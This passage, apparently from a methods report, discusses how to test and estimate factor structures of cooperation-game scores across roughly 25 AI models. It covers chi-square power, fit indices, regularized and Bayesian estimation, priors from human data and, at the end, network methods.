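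More games make the problem worse. *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis* (He, Wang and Xu, 2020) examines how quickly the number of indicators, here games, can grow with the sample size N before the chi-square approximation fails. The number of games must stay small relative to the square root of N without a correction, or relative to N to the power 2/3 with Bartlett's correction. For 25 models, these quantities are 5 and 8.5. They are growth rates, not exact cutoffs, but ten games is clearly not small relative to either. With 25 models, the test cannot be run on all 38 games, because maximum likelihood does not work with more games than models.

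These corrections also assume normally distributed scores, but cooperation rates lie between 0 and 1, and in some games most models will be near one end. Although Satorra and Bentler's rescaled statistic allows for other distributions, Deng and colleagues report that, with many indicators, it can reject a true hypothesis anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

Shared developers cause a larger error, which none of the corrections address. In the earlier example with five developers, clustering doubled the variance of chance correlations. If the unique parts of the games cluster as strongly, T also roughly doubles, and even the corrected test would reject a true one-factor hypothesis in most samples. A significant result may therefore mean only that some models share a developer. To allow for this, the analyst can simulate tables from the fitted one-factor solution, with the same developer families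 and a plausible resemblance within each, and see how large T becomes when the hypothesis is true.

### Missing a second factor

*Interpreting the likelihood ratio statistic in factor models* (Geweke and Singleton, 1980) used simulations to test the chi-square approximation for that statistic, T. The approximation seemed adequate from about 30 units upwards when certain regularity conditions held, but it was misleading at every sample size tried when they failed. The conditions fail, for instance, when the analyst fits more factors than the population has. So if one factor is enough, the drop in T from adding a second exploratory factor does not follow the usual chi-square distribution, and the analyst cannot use that distribution to test whether the second factor is needed.

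Their study also contained a more optimistic result, that the test "has considerable power even when the sample size is only 10". Power is the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis. Schönemann (1981), in *Power as a function of communality in factor analysis*, replied that the power came from the simulation's communalities, which were on average far higher than any in French's review of 20 years of factor-analytic work. Schönemann found that with more realistic communalities, power was barely above the 5% false-alarm rate at 30 units and still poor at 100.

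The test's power depends heavily on communality, as the two-group population shows. When the one-factor hypothesis is false, T approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, whose mean exceeds the degrees of freedom by the multiplier times the population F. With the uncorrected multiplier, the excess is 24 × 0.71 = 17, and the textbook formula gives a power of about 55%. With Bartlett's multiplier, the excess is 13.6 and the power is about 43%. A test with 25 independent models would miss the second factor roughly half the time.

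The table repeats the corrected calculation for other populations with two groups of five games.

| Communality of each game | Correlation between the two factors | F | Power, 25 models | Power, 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 15% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 43% | 89% |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 3.4 | over 99% | over 99% |

Three of the rows describe the same relation between two traits, measured with different precision. The first row is consistent with Schönemann and the last with Geweke and Singleton, so both could be right about the populations they had in mind.

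Repeated trials could bring AI models closer to the last row than people are, but variance specific to each game may well keep communalities near 0.5. At that level, a test needs about 43 independent models to reach 80% power when the two factors correlate at 0.6, and about 108 when they correlate at 0.8.

The chi-square test still does better than parallel analysis, which found the second factor in only about a quarter of samples of 25. With enough models, the chi-square test can also separate factors that correlate above 0.8.

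### Naming the groups in advance

Much of the test's weakness comes from its 35 degrees of freedom. It is a single test for every possible departure from the one-factor model, so chance variation in 35 directions can hide a real departure in one of them.

An analyst who suspects a particular division, such as one between sharing money and trusting a partner, can test it directly. The two-factor hypothesis assigns five games to each factor and adds one parameter, the correlation between the factors. The one-factor hypothesis is the special case in which that correlation is 1, so the difference between the two T values provides a test with one degree of freedom. For the two-group population with communalities of 0.5, the power of this test is, by rough calculation, about 90% with 25 independent models, twice that of the general test.

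The gain depends on choosing the groups before seeing the correlations. There are 126 ways to divide ten games into two groups of five, and an analyst who tries many of them will find one that seems to fit better. The reference distribution is also approximate, since a correlation of 1 is the largest possible value.

A direct test also estimates how distinct the two traits are. With 25 models and a true factor correlation of 0.6, a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. That would rule out a single factor, but the two traits could still be almost unrelated or nearly the same.

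### Fit indices with few models

Researchers often set the chi-square result aside and report fit indices, on the grounds that no hypothesis is exactly true. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the excess misfit over the degrees of freedom:

RMSEA = √[(T − df) / (df × (N − 1))], or 0 if T is below df

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures improvement over a baseline hypothesis that all correlations are zero:

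CFI = 1 − (T − df) / (T₀ − df₀)

where T₀ and df₀ belong to the baseline and negative differences again count as zero. By common convention, an RMSEA of up to about 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95 indicate good fit.

Both indices are calculated from T, so errors in T affect them too. With 25 models, 10 games and a population in which one factor is enough, the RMSEA would exceed 0.06 in about 70% of samples without a correction and in about a third with Bartlett's correction. In the two-group population, where one factor is not enough, the corrected RMSEA would still be 0.06 or lower in about one sample in six.

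Jackson, Voth and Frey (2013), in *A Note on Sample Size and Solution Propriety*, give a more extreme example. They simulated six factors with six indicators each and loadings of 0.8, then fitted the correct factor model to samples of 25 units. The chi-square test rejected it every time, with an average RMSEA of 0.285 and an average CFI of 0.326. Swain's correction improved these to 0.126 and 0.869, which still indicate poor fit. With 200 units, the uncorrected RMSEA was 0.018 and the uncorrected CFI was 0.990. Part of the failure at 25 units may be due to having more indicators (36) than units, because the software had to alter the covariance matrix before it could fit the model.

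The CFI is especially unstable when games correlate weakly, because its denominator is then small. Suppose the one-factor hypothesis is true and the corrected T is one standard deviation above its mean. The CFI is then about 0.95 if all games load 0.8 on the factor, but about 0.6 if they all load 0.39.

Even with unlimited data, a one-factor model can fit better when the games measure cooperation less well, so the conventional cutoffs do not show how close one factor comes to being enough. If two factors correlate at 0.6, the population RMSEA of the one-factor model is 0.06 when the communalities are 0.25, 0.14 when they are 0.5, and 0.31 when they are 0.8. A low RMSEA from games with low loadings is therefore weak evidence for a single factor.

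### How many units a usable solution needs

A factor model can't be tested until the computation produces an admissible solution. *The effect of sampling error on convergence, improper solutions* (Anderson, 1984) found that confirmatory analyses failed to converge or gave impossible estimates more often when samples were smaller and factors had fewer indicators.

Gagné and Hancock (2006) related the required sample size to H, a measure of reliability equal to the square of the highest possible correlation between an estimated score and its factor. Four games with loadings of 0.8 give an H of 0.88, while twelve games with loadings of 0.4 give only 0.70. Adding more games can thus partly compensate for low loadings, even when the added games also have low loadings.

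Gagné and Hancock studied three factors, and Jackson and colleagues extended the work to as many as 16. For each condition they looked for the smallest sample, out of six sizes from 25 to 1,000, that gave 1,000 proper solutions in at most 1,100 attempts. A proper solution is one that converges without a Heywood case or other impossible value. They then asked in addition that the chi-square test, with or without Swain's correction, reject the true hypothesis at close to the nominal 5% rate. These are their results for three factors:

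| Indicators per factor | Proper solutions, loadings 0.4 | Proper solutions, loadings 0.8 | Also a sound test, loadings 0.4 | Also a sound test, loadings 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 1,000 | 400 | over 1,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 25 | 200 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 50 | 25 | 200 | 100 |

Twenty-five units were enough for proper solutions when loadings were 0.8 and each factor had at least four indicators, but never when loadings were 0.4. Some conditions with 25 or 50 units produced so few proper solutions in up to 5,000 attempts that Jackson and colleagues left both sample sizes out of their analysis of the test.

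The last two columns do not fall steadily because more indicators helped the computation but made the test less accurate. The 200 in the fourth row, where better indicators seem to need more units, is partly an artifact of the method, since the corrected rejection rates in smaller samples only just missed the accepted range.

The table has no column for one factor, which should be easier. Wolf, Harrington and colleagues (2013) simulated that case in *Sample Size Requirements for Structural Equation Models*. They required adequate power and unbiased estimates as well as proper solutions, and their minimum ranged from 30 to 460 units across all the hypotheses they tested. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures*, which used their results to plan a study, reports that one factor with loadings of 0.5 required 190 units with three or four indicators and 90 with six or eight.

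*Three-Factor Structure of the eHealth Literacy Scale* reports that Wolf and colleagues required at least 150 units for three factors with loadings of 0.8 and fewer than four indicators each. Jackson and colleagues needed only 50 for three factors with three indicators each and the same loadings. Wolf and colleagues' stricter criteria probably account for much of the difference. A study of 25 AI models will therefore probably produce an admissible one-factor solution if its games load highly, but it would have far fewer units than Wolf and colleagues' standard requires if they load around 0.5.

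### Adding group factors to a general one

Few researchers would expect one factor to explain everything that ten cooperation games share. A more plausible hypothesis is that there is a general cooperative factor plus a smaller factor for each group of games. Each game then loads on both the general factor and its group's factor. For ten games in two groups, this model has 30 parameters and 25 degrees of freedom.

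The number of parameters is not the only problem, because different sets of loadings can produce the same correlations. In the two-group population, a general factor with squared loadings of 0.3 on every game explains the correlations between groups, and group factors with squared loadings of 0.2 explain the additional correlation within each group. But the correlations are the same if the squared general loadings are 0.5 in the first group and 0.18 in the second, since √0.5 × √0.18 is also 0.3. The first group then has no factor of its own, and the squared group loadings in the second are 0.32. Even data from an unlimited number of models could not show whether sharing games or trusting games measure general cooperativeness better.

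A third group of games would resolve this, for the same reason that three games are enough to determine three loadings on one factor. The general loadings would then depend on the correlations between groups, and estimates of those correlations from 25 models are imprecise.

Hypotheses in which every score depends on two factors have often been hard to estimate. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, examined data in which each score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. The usual hypothesis has a factor for every trait and every method, and it gave proper solutions for only 24% of 255 matrices built from real data and 22% of 180 simulated ones. An alternative that replaced the method factors with correlations between the unique parts of scores from the same method gave proper solutions for 99% and 96%. An analyst of cooperation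 games could similarly keep one general factor and let the unique parts correlate within each group. That is easier to estimate, but with few models the analyst should allow only the correlations that the design of the games suggests beforehand. Estimators that prevent impossible values would also make the computation succeed more often, but they would not make the data more informative.

Flexible hypotheses can also fit too well. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six factor structures using more than 4,000 models' scores on six benchmarks. A single factor had an RMSEA of 0.06. A general factor plus a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark had 0.05, and allowing the benchmark factors to correlate lowered it to 0.04. But the correlated version, which fit best by RMSEA, was much worse at predicting answers held out of the fitting. On a scale where 0.5 is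 guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the single factor and 0.95 for the uncorrelated version.

Many of the 4,000 entries are fine-tunes or merges of a few base models, so the effective sample is smaller than 4,000. It is still far larger than any set of frontier models, but the most flexible structure fitted patterns that did not carry over to new answers. With 25 models, a better RMSEA would be no reason to prefer a more complicated hypothesis.

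### Reading a non-significant result

Suppose the corrected test of one factor on ten games and 25 independent models gives a T of 41, well below the critical value of 49.8. The correlations are then compatible with a single factor. The result is also some evidence against cooperation being two nearly separate dispositions. If communalities are around 0.5 and the games fall into two equal groups, the test would reject a single factor in at least 80% of samples when the two factors correlate at about 0.3 or less.

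With so few models, a good one-factor fit is little evidence against two dispositions that correlate at 0.6, and almost none against two that correlate at 0.8. The analyst should report the test's power against specific alternatives like these, because a good fit alone doesn't show whether the test could have detected a second factor.

The test also doesn't establish that there is any common factor. If ten games are unrelated, their correlations are zero, and a one-factor solution with loadings of zero reproduces them exactly. The analyst also has to show that the loadings are positive and reasonably large. Even then, the factor could be release date rather than a general tendency to cooperate.

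## Regularized and Bayesian estimation

A one-factor solution for ten games has 20 parameters, and 25 models provide little information about each. An analyst who can't test more models can make additional assumptions instead. Regularization pulls estimates towards simple values, such as correlations of zero, or keeps them within set limits. Bayesian estimation starts from a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The two methods overlap because many of the penalties used in regularization amount to a prior.

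Regularized and Bayesian estimation both accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias, so a slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average. However, if the penalty or prior favours a single factor, the analysis will tend to find one whether or not it exists.

### Shrinking the correlation matrix

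The simplest method multiplies every correlation by the same number below 1:

shrunk matrix = (1 − a) × R + a × I

Shrinkage replaces the observed correlation matrix R with (1 − a)R + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a lies between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue ℓ of R becomes (1 − a)ℓ + a. With 38 games and 25 models, at least 14 eigenvalues of R are zero, so R has no inverse. Setting a = 0.2 raises these eigenvalues to 0.2, and maximum likelihood estimation can then run, although its test statistic no longer follows the usual chi-square distribution. Ridge methods add a constant to the diagonal of R, which gives the same matrix after rescaling.

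Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed how to choose a from the data so as to minimize the expected squared error. For correlations shrunk towards zero, their approach gives roughly

a = sum of the correlations' sampling variances / sum of the squared observed correlations

Suppose that ten games all correlate at 0.3 and 25 independent models play them. Each observed correlation has a sampling variance of about 0.035 and an expected square of 0.09 + 0.035 = 0.125, so the best shrinkage weight a is 0.035 / 0.125, or about 0.28. Shrinkage turns an observed correlation of 0.30 into 0.22 and reduces the typical error from 0.19 to 0.16. If some models share developers and this doubles the sampling variance, the best a rises to about 0.43. An analyst who used the variance for independent models would instead set a to about 0.22, because clustering increases the average squared correlation but not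 the variance the analyst assumes.

Shrinkage of this kind doesn't improve the pattern of loadings. Multiplying all correlations by 1 − a multiplies every loading in a least-squares one-factor solution by √(1 − a), so the order of the games and the congruence stay the same. Shrinkage can, however, bring an impossible communality back below 1. In the earlier three-game example, a low correlation between the public goods and trust games gave the prisoner's dilemma a communality of 1.08. With a = 0.2 this falls to 0.86, still far from the true 0.64.

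Analysts can also shrink the correlations towards their average instead of towards zero. This is a poor way to test for a general factor, because a matrix with equal positive correlations fits one factor perfectly. In the population with two groups of games, correlations are 0.5 within groups and 0.3 between them. Shrinking them halfway to their average of 0.39 gives 0.44 and 0.34, which halves the difference that indicates a second factor.

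Estimation remains difficult when there are more games than models. Hasegawa, Tamura and Okada (2026), in *Covariance-Based Structural Equation Modeling in Small-Sample Settings with p>n*, classify existing methods by how the number of indicators compares with the number of units. They list ridge and lasso penalties for cases where the two numbers are about equal, and only Bayesian and component-based methods for cases with more indicators than units. Their own method splits the indicators into two blocks, each smaller than the number of units, and assumes one factor per block. With 38 games and 25 models, each block could have 19 games. The method fits each block by maximum likelihood, then uses the correlations between blocks to estimate how the two factors are related.

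In experiments, the method mainly improved the sign and direction of the estimates. This could help show whether cooperativeness in one half of the games goes with cooperativeness in the other. However, the second step removes small covariances between the blocks as noise. Two games with loadings of 0.4 correlate at only 0.16, less than the standard error of 0.20 with 25 models, so this step could easily discard real links.

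### One parameter for all the unique variances

Jung and Takane introduced regularized exploratory factor analysis in 2008, and Jung and Lee developed it further in 2011. Ordinary factor analysis estimates a separate unique variance for every game. The regularized method first makes a quick tentative estimate of each, then assumes that the true values are proportional to these:

unique variance of game j = c × tentative estimate for game j

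Only c remains to be estimated, so the unique variances of ten games require one parameter instead of ten. For any value of c, the analyst subtracts the unique variances from the diagonal of R and computes the loadings directly from the first eigenvalue of the resulting matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. The analyst then chooses the value of c that gives the best fit.

Under the version called the anti-image assumption, the tentative estimate is the share of a game's variance that the other games together cannot predict. In small samples this share is too low. With 25 models and ten unrelated games, nine games would by chance predict about 9/24, or 38%, of the variance in the tenth. The share is too low by roughly the same proportion for every game, so c can correct much of the error. This version requires the inverse of R, so it does not work with more games than models. In that case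 the analyst can assume equal unique variances, but the loadings are then proportional to those of the first principal component.

The next table shows the anti-image version, with c chosen by least squares, applied to the three-game example. The true loadings, in the order listed, are 0.80 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.70 for the public goods game and 0.60 for the trust game.

| Public goods–trust correlation | Ordinary loadings | Regularized loadings |
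|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (one standard error low) | 1.02–1.04, 0.54, 0.46 | 0.78, 0.64, 0.55 |
| 0.42 (true value) | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.71, 0.64 |
| 0.59 (one standard error high) | 0.67, 0.83, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.78, 0.73 |

In the first row, regularization lowers the impossible loading of about 1.04 to 0.78, close to the true value. The middle row shows that the method makes the loadings too similar even when the correlations contain no error. In the last row, the ordinary estimates looked fine but ranked the games wrongly, and regularization does not correct the ranking.

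Jung, Seo and Park (2020), in *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes*, tested the method on data with a general factor and two or four group factors, the structure many researchers expect from cooperation games. They simulated 10, 20, 30 and 50 units, with four or eight indicators per group and loadings of 0.40, 0.55 or 0.70. They compared the method with unweighted least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between observed and implied correlations. The average error in the general factor's loadings was 0.15 with regularization and 0.17 without. Regularization helped most when loadings were 0.40.

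These averages cover only samples in which least squares gave a proper solution, so they leave out its worst failures. Congruence was poor for both methods with 10 or 20 units. With regularization, it reached 0.85, a fair level, at about 30 units. The simulation contained no minor factors or other misfit, and Jung, Seo and Park acknowledge that such misfit could make results worse with real data.

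An earlier simulation study, Jung's (2013) *Exploratory factor analysis with small sample sizes*, found that regularization recovered the structure better when there were many factors, while least squares did better when there were few. In the 2020 study, by contrast, regularization had its clearest advantage with two group factors. One likely reason is that the 2020 procedure extracts the general factor from the correlations between group factors. Two group factors have only one correlation, which cannot determine two loadings, so the estimates depend on the extra assumption that regularization adds. The 2013 result is more relevant to a plain one-factor solution, and it favours least squares.

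Researchers have used the method on real samples of this size. *Evaluation of a conceptual framework for predicting navigation performance in virtual reality* applied it to eight tasks performed by 20 people. *Individual Differences in Different Measures of Opioid Self-Administration in Rats* fitted one factor to four measures, with an N of 38. Ordinary principal axis factoring gave one measure an impossible loading of −1.03, while two regularized analyses gave −0.63 and −0.64. But the regularized analyses also excluded five outliers, so regularization may not explain the whole change. The two regularized loadings still had standard errors of about 0.14.

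Waller's *Regularized Factor Analysis* documents an R function that runs the method. The function takes the correlation matrix and the number of factors but not the number of units, so the same correlations give the same loadings whether they come from 25 models or 2,500. The analyst has to assess the uncertainty separately.

### Penalties on loadings and unique variances

A penalty lowers the likelihood of solutions that the analyst considers implausible. Two penalties designed to prevent Heywood cases subtract one of these quantities from the log-likelihood:

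k × sum of (λ² / ψ), or k × sum of (1 / ψ)

Here λ is a game's loading, ψ is its unique variance, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Akaike proposed the first penalty in 1987, and Kei Hirose and colleagues proposed the second in 2011. Both penalties grow without limit as a unique variance approaches zero, so the best solution always has positive unique variances.

The strength of the penalty, k, matters a great deal. *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki, 2025) compares a full-strength k of N/2 with a soft k of √(2/N), which for 25 models are 12.5 and 0.28. The soft version of the second penalty subtracts 0.8 points from the log-likelihood for a unique variance of 0.36 and 28 points for one of 0.01, so it hardly changes ordinary solutions but strongly discourages near-impossible ones.

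A simulation with three factors compared maximum likelihood with soft and full-strength penalties at 50, 100 and 400 units, using 1,000 samples per condition. Maximum likelihood produced many Heywood cases, and both strengths of penalty removed nearly all of them. The soft penalties also had some of the smallest errors. The full-strength penalties consistently underestimated the products of loadings, which are the correlations that the factors imply.

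With full-strength penalties, the analysis also missed strong factors. In one condition, two factors had loadings of 0.8 and a third had loadings of 0.3. Sterzinger and colleagues chose the number of factors with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. With 50 units, they selected one factor in every sample under either full-strength penalty, but two factors in 98% of samples under the soft penalties, missing only the weak one. An analyst using a badly scaled penalty could therefore report one general factor from data with two strong, unrelated ones.

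The soft penalties also worked on real data from nine tests with 421 observations, where they reduced one test's communality from 14.1 under two-factor maximum likelihood to 0.88. The guarantee against Heywood cases requires an invertible correlation matrix, so it does not extend to 38 games and 25 models.

Other penalties are meant to simplify the pattern of loadings. The lasso penalizes loadings in proportion to their absolute size and sets some of them to exactly zero. *regsem* (2017), which describes software for such penalties, reports that they produced fewer false positives and false negatives than maximum likelihood in its simulations. But for a general cooperative factor, a zero can be misleading. Suppose the penalty sets every estimated loading smaller than 0.2 to zero. With 25 models, the estimate for a true loading of 0.3 would be zero in about 30% of samples, even if the models'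 factor scores were known. The analyst might then conclude that the game does not measure cooperativeness.

Hirose and Terada penalize the products of each indicator's loadings on different factors, which pushes the loadings toward a pattern where each indicator loads on only one factor. A single-factor model has no such products, so the penalty has no effect.

### Bounded estimation

Bounded estimation keeps the search for a solution within limits calculated from the data. Rosseel (2020), in *Improving The Success Rate Of Optimization Algorithms In Psychometric Software*, starts from the fact that an indicator's variance is the sum of a common part and a unique part:

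s² = λ² × (variance of the factor) + ψ

The unique variance ψ should therefore lie between 0 and s². If the first indicator's loading is fixed at 1 to set the factor's scale, and its reliability is at least 0.1, the factor's variance is at least 0.1 × s₁². Another indicator's loading then cannot exceed √(s² / (0.1 × s₁²)), which is 3.16 for standardized scores. Rosseel widens these limits slightly because the search works better with some extra room.

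The test case had two factors with three indicators each, and one factor affected the other. The table shows how often ordinary estimation failed in this case and in the simulation by Jung, Seo and Park.

| Study and type of failure | Units | Ordinary method | With added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosseel, no convergence | 10 | 48.7% | 0% |
| Rosseel, no convergence | 25 | 21.4% | 0% |
| Rosseel, no convergence | 50 | 6.1% | 0% |
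| Jung, Seo and Park, improper solution | 10 | about 80% | 0% |
| Jung, Seo and Park, improper solution | 20 | about 20% | 0% |
| Jung, Seo and Park, improper solution | 30 or 50 | 0% | 0% |

Convergence does not guarantee a sensible answer. In one sample of 20 units, ordinary estimation stopped at a loading of 302 and a unique variance of −415. Bounded estimation gave a loading of 2.0, but the unique variance was −0.47, which was the widened lower limit. An estimate on a bound is a warning sign, just like a Heywood case.

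### Priors on loadings and unique variances

In Bayesian estimation, the probability of a set of parameter values after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which the log of the prior acts as a penalty. Akaike's penalty, for example, corresponds to a normal prior on λ / √ψ with a mean of zero. For 25 models, the prior's standard deviation is 0.2 in the full-strength version and 1.33 in the soft version. A game with a loading of 0.8 has λ / √ψ = 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, which is about one standard deviation from the mean under the soft prior but more than six under the full-strength prior.

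Unlike a penalized estimate, a Bayesian analysis gives a full distribution for each loading, called the posterior. A prior that allows only positive unique variances rules out negative estimates of them. *Matrix Decomposition-Based Approach to Estimate the STARTS Model* (2026) found no improper solutions with Bayesian estimation of a model for repeated measurements, while other estimators often produced them. Its conditions included samples of 200 units, far more than any study of frontier models will have.

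A very wide prior can contain strong assumptions, even when an analyst chooses it to avoid influencing the result. Suppose a game's unique variance is 1 and its loading has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The communality is then λ² / (λ² + 1), which exceeds 0.9 whenever the loading is above 3 or below −3. Under this prior, the probability of such a loading is 76%, so the analyst has assumed that the game is probably a nearly perfect indicator.

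With hundreds of units the data usually outweigh such a prior, but with 25 they may not. Daniel McNeish warned in 2016 that Bayesian estimation with default priors can do worse than methods based on maximum likelihood in small samples. In a 2020 review of simulation studies, Smid, McNeish and colleagues concluded that default priors can bias estimates severely, often more than non-Bayesian methods do, and that carefully chosen priors reduced the bias. *Rank-deficiencies in a reduced information latent variable model* (2019) reports that a modern Bayesian sampler still gave biased estimates for a hypothesis about which the data held little information.

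Reversing the signs of all loadings and all factor scores leaves the fit unchanged, so analysts sometimes use priors that allow only positive loadings to avoid the ambiguity. Every game will then load positively, even if the games are unrelated or some measure the opposite of cooperation. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a general cooperative factor requires positive loadings. Fixing the sign of the loading for one clear indicator, such as the prisoner's dilemma, also resolves the ambiguity and leaves the other signs to be estimated.

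Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed using priors more selectively in 2012. A confirmatory model normally fixes cross-loadings, the loadings of indicators on factors other than their own, at exactly zero. They replaced these zeros with normal priors that have a mean of 0 and a small variance. A variance of 0.01, for example, puts 95% of the probability between about −0.2 and 0.2. A trust game could then load slightly on a sharing factor without making the model fit poorly.

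A one-factor hypothesis has no cross-loadings, but the analyst can put similar priors on the covariances between unique parts. For ten games, this adds 45 parameters to the existing 20, while the correlation matrix supplies only 55 numbers. The priors provide the missing information, but they can also hide a second factor. In the two-group population, the best one-factor solution misses the correlations by only 0.11 within groups and 0.09 between them. A prior standard deviation of 0.1 readily allows errors of that size, so a single factor would appear to be enough.

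### The same correlation with two priors

The effect of a prior is easiest to see with one correlation. Suppose that trust and public goods contributions correlate at 0.4 across 25 independent models. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, the estimate is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(N − 3). Here z is 0.424 and the standard error is 1/√22 = 0.213. Converted back to correlations, the 95% interval from the data alone runs from 0.01 to 0.69.

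A sceptical analyst might use a normal prior on the z scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The posterior mean is the average of the estimate and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The data have a precision of 22 and the prior has 1/0.3² = 11.1:

posterior mean = (22 × 0.424 + 11.1 × 0) / (22 + 11.1) = 0.28

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(22 + 11.1) = 0.17

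This converts to a correlation of 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.55. A second analyst expects the games to correlate at 0.3 and centres the prior there, with the same standard deviation. This analyst gets a correlation of 0.37, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.62. Only the second analyst can exclude zero, although both have the same data.

| Prior | 25 independent models | 12.8 effective models |
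|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0 | 0.27 (−0.06 to 0.55) | 0.20 (−0.23 to 0.56) |
| Centred on 0.3 | 0.37 (0.04 to 0.62) | 0.35 (−0.07 to 0.66) |

The last column uses the effective sample size from the example with five developers. Both intervals in that column include zero, so the favourable result also depended on treating the models as independent.

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 carries as much information as a correlation estimated from about 14 models, which is more than half the actual sample and more than the entire effective sample. With 33 independent models and the same observed correlation of 0.4, the analyst could exclude zero even under the sceptical prior. With 25, the analyst should choose several reasonable priors before seeing the correlations and report the results for each.

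### Priors from human data

Studies of people playing the same games can supply a prior, but at full weight their results would overwhelm the data on models. If a study of 1,000 people found a correlation of 0.3, combining it directly with the 0.4 from 25 models would give 0.30, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.36, which is essentially the human result. The prior in the example has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it gives the 1,000 people only as much weight as about 14 models and leaves a 15% chance that the true correlation is negative.

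A prior based on human data is defensible if the games and scoring match those used with people, the analyst discounts the human data heavily, and the conclusion also holds under a prior centred on zero. The main argument for such a prior is that models learn from human text, in which generosity in one setting may often go with generosity in another. Using human data to plan a study, or to keep unique variances in a plausible range, is easier to justify than using them to establish that the general factor exists.

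The main objection is that models may differ from one another for reasons that have no human counterpart. Kearns argues that model size dominates differences in benchmark scores, so ordinary factor analysis extracts capabilities that largely reflect the number of parameters. People have no equivalent of model size. For cooperation, a developer's training policy could have a similar effect. Even if every model had learned perfectly how traits go together in people, the differences between models could still reflect company policies. A correlation across people would then be a poor guide to the correlation across models.

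Earlier AI models are a more relevant source, if the new sample does not include them or their close relatives. But developers change how they train models, and cooperation has moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google, so the analyst should discount these data too.

### A hierarchical analysis of individual choices

Most analyses reduce each model's play in a game to an average. A hierarchical analysis works with the individual choices instead. For a game in which a model either cooperates or does not, one version is

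log-odds of cooperating = μ + λF + u

F = developer's average + model's own deviation

The log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of cooperating. μ is the game's general level, λ is its loading, and u is a particular model's lasting peculiarity in that game. Chance variation between rounds enters separately, through P. Including the developer's average keeps the analysis from treating related models as independent. u should also have a developer part, because a company may train its models for a particular game.

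This approach handles unequal numbers of rounds well. Suppose models cooperate 40% of the time on average, and one model never cooperates in five rounds. The reliability calculated earlier for five rounds is 0.56, so a simple version of the estimate is 0.56 × 0% + 0.44 × 40%, or about 18%. After 20 rounds without cooperation, the reliability is 0.83 and the estimate falls to about 7%.

It also corrects correlations for noise, so with the reliabilities of 0.5 used earlier, an observed correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.4. This removes the downward bias, but with 25 models it also raises the standard error from 0.20 to about 0.39, so the evidence that the correlation differs from zero is no stronger.

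Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, applied a hierarchical method to hundreds of models' scores on 12 benchmarks. In this method, each family of models has its own underlying abilities, and a model's abilities equal its family's plus the effects of observable features such as size and amount of training data. Two models with the same family and features therefore have identical abilities. That would be too restrictive for cooperation, so the equation above includes a deviation for each model.

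The proof that the estimates approach the true values requires the number of families to grow while the number of models in each family stays fixed. A study with five developers is far from that condition. It would estimate the spread between developers from five averages, so the prior on that spread could strongly affect the result.

### Stable estimates from too few units

Rosseel's sample of 20 units shows that an estimate can be very uncertain even when the computation succeeds. The true effect of one factor on the other was 0.25. Estimation with bounds gave −0.10 with a standard error of 0.23, so the estimate had the wrong sign and was compatible with both no effect and the true effect.

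In an analysis of cooperation games, soft penalties, bounds and sensible priors can also prevent impossible loadings and make the estimates vary less from sample to sample. They cannot make 25 related models as informative as 25 independent ones. If an interval narrows without new models or better measurements, the extra precision comes from the assumptions.

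## Network methods and why they need more models

A psychometric network describes the correlations between games without the unobserved trait that factor analysis uses to explain them. Each game is a node, and an edge between two games represents the correlation that remains after controlling for all the other games. Psychologists often draw such networks for symptoms. Epskamp, Kruis and Marsman (2016), in *Estimating Psychopathological Networks*, give the example of insomnia leading to fatigue, which leads to concentration problems, without an underlying disorder causing all three.

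Researchers can also use networks to count dimensions. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* present a network method as a complement to parallel analysis, or even a substitute for it.

### Partial correlations as edges

The strength of an edge is a partial correlation. To find it for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game in a set of ten, the analyst predicts each of the two from the other eight games and correlates the prediction errors. The inverse of the correlation matrix, K, gives all the edges at once:

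partial correlation of games i and j = −kᵢⱼ / √(kᵢᵢ × kⱼⱼ)

If cooperation in the public goods game affected trust only through the prisoner's dilemma, all three games would correlate, but the edge between public goods and trust would be zero.

A general factor produces no such zeros. Golino and Epskamp (2017), in *Exploratory graph analysis*, explain that two indicators of the same factor stay related whatever other indicators the analyst holds fixed, because none of these is the factor itself. The edges do become weak, however. If all p games correlate at r, every partial correlation is

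r / (1 + (p − 2) × r)

If ten games all correlate at 0.3, each edge has a weight of 0.3 / (1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 0.09. Adding more games makes the edges weaker.

### Exploratory graph analysis

Inverting an observed correlation matrix directly gives unstable edges in small samples, and none of them is exactly zero. The graphical lasso instead chooses the K that maximizes

ln|K| − tr(SK) − w × (sum of the sizes of the off-diagonal entries of K)

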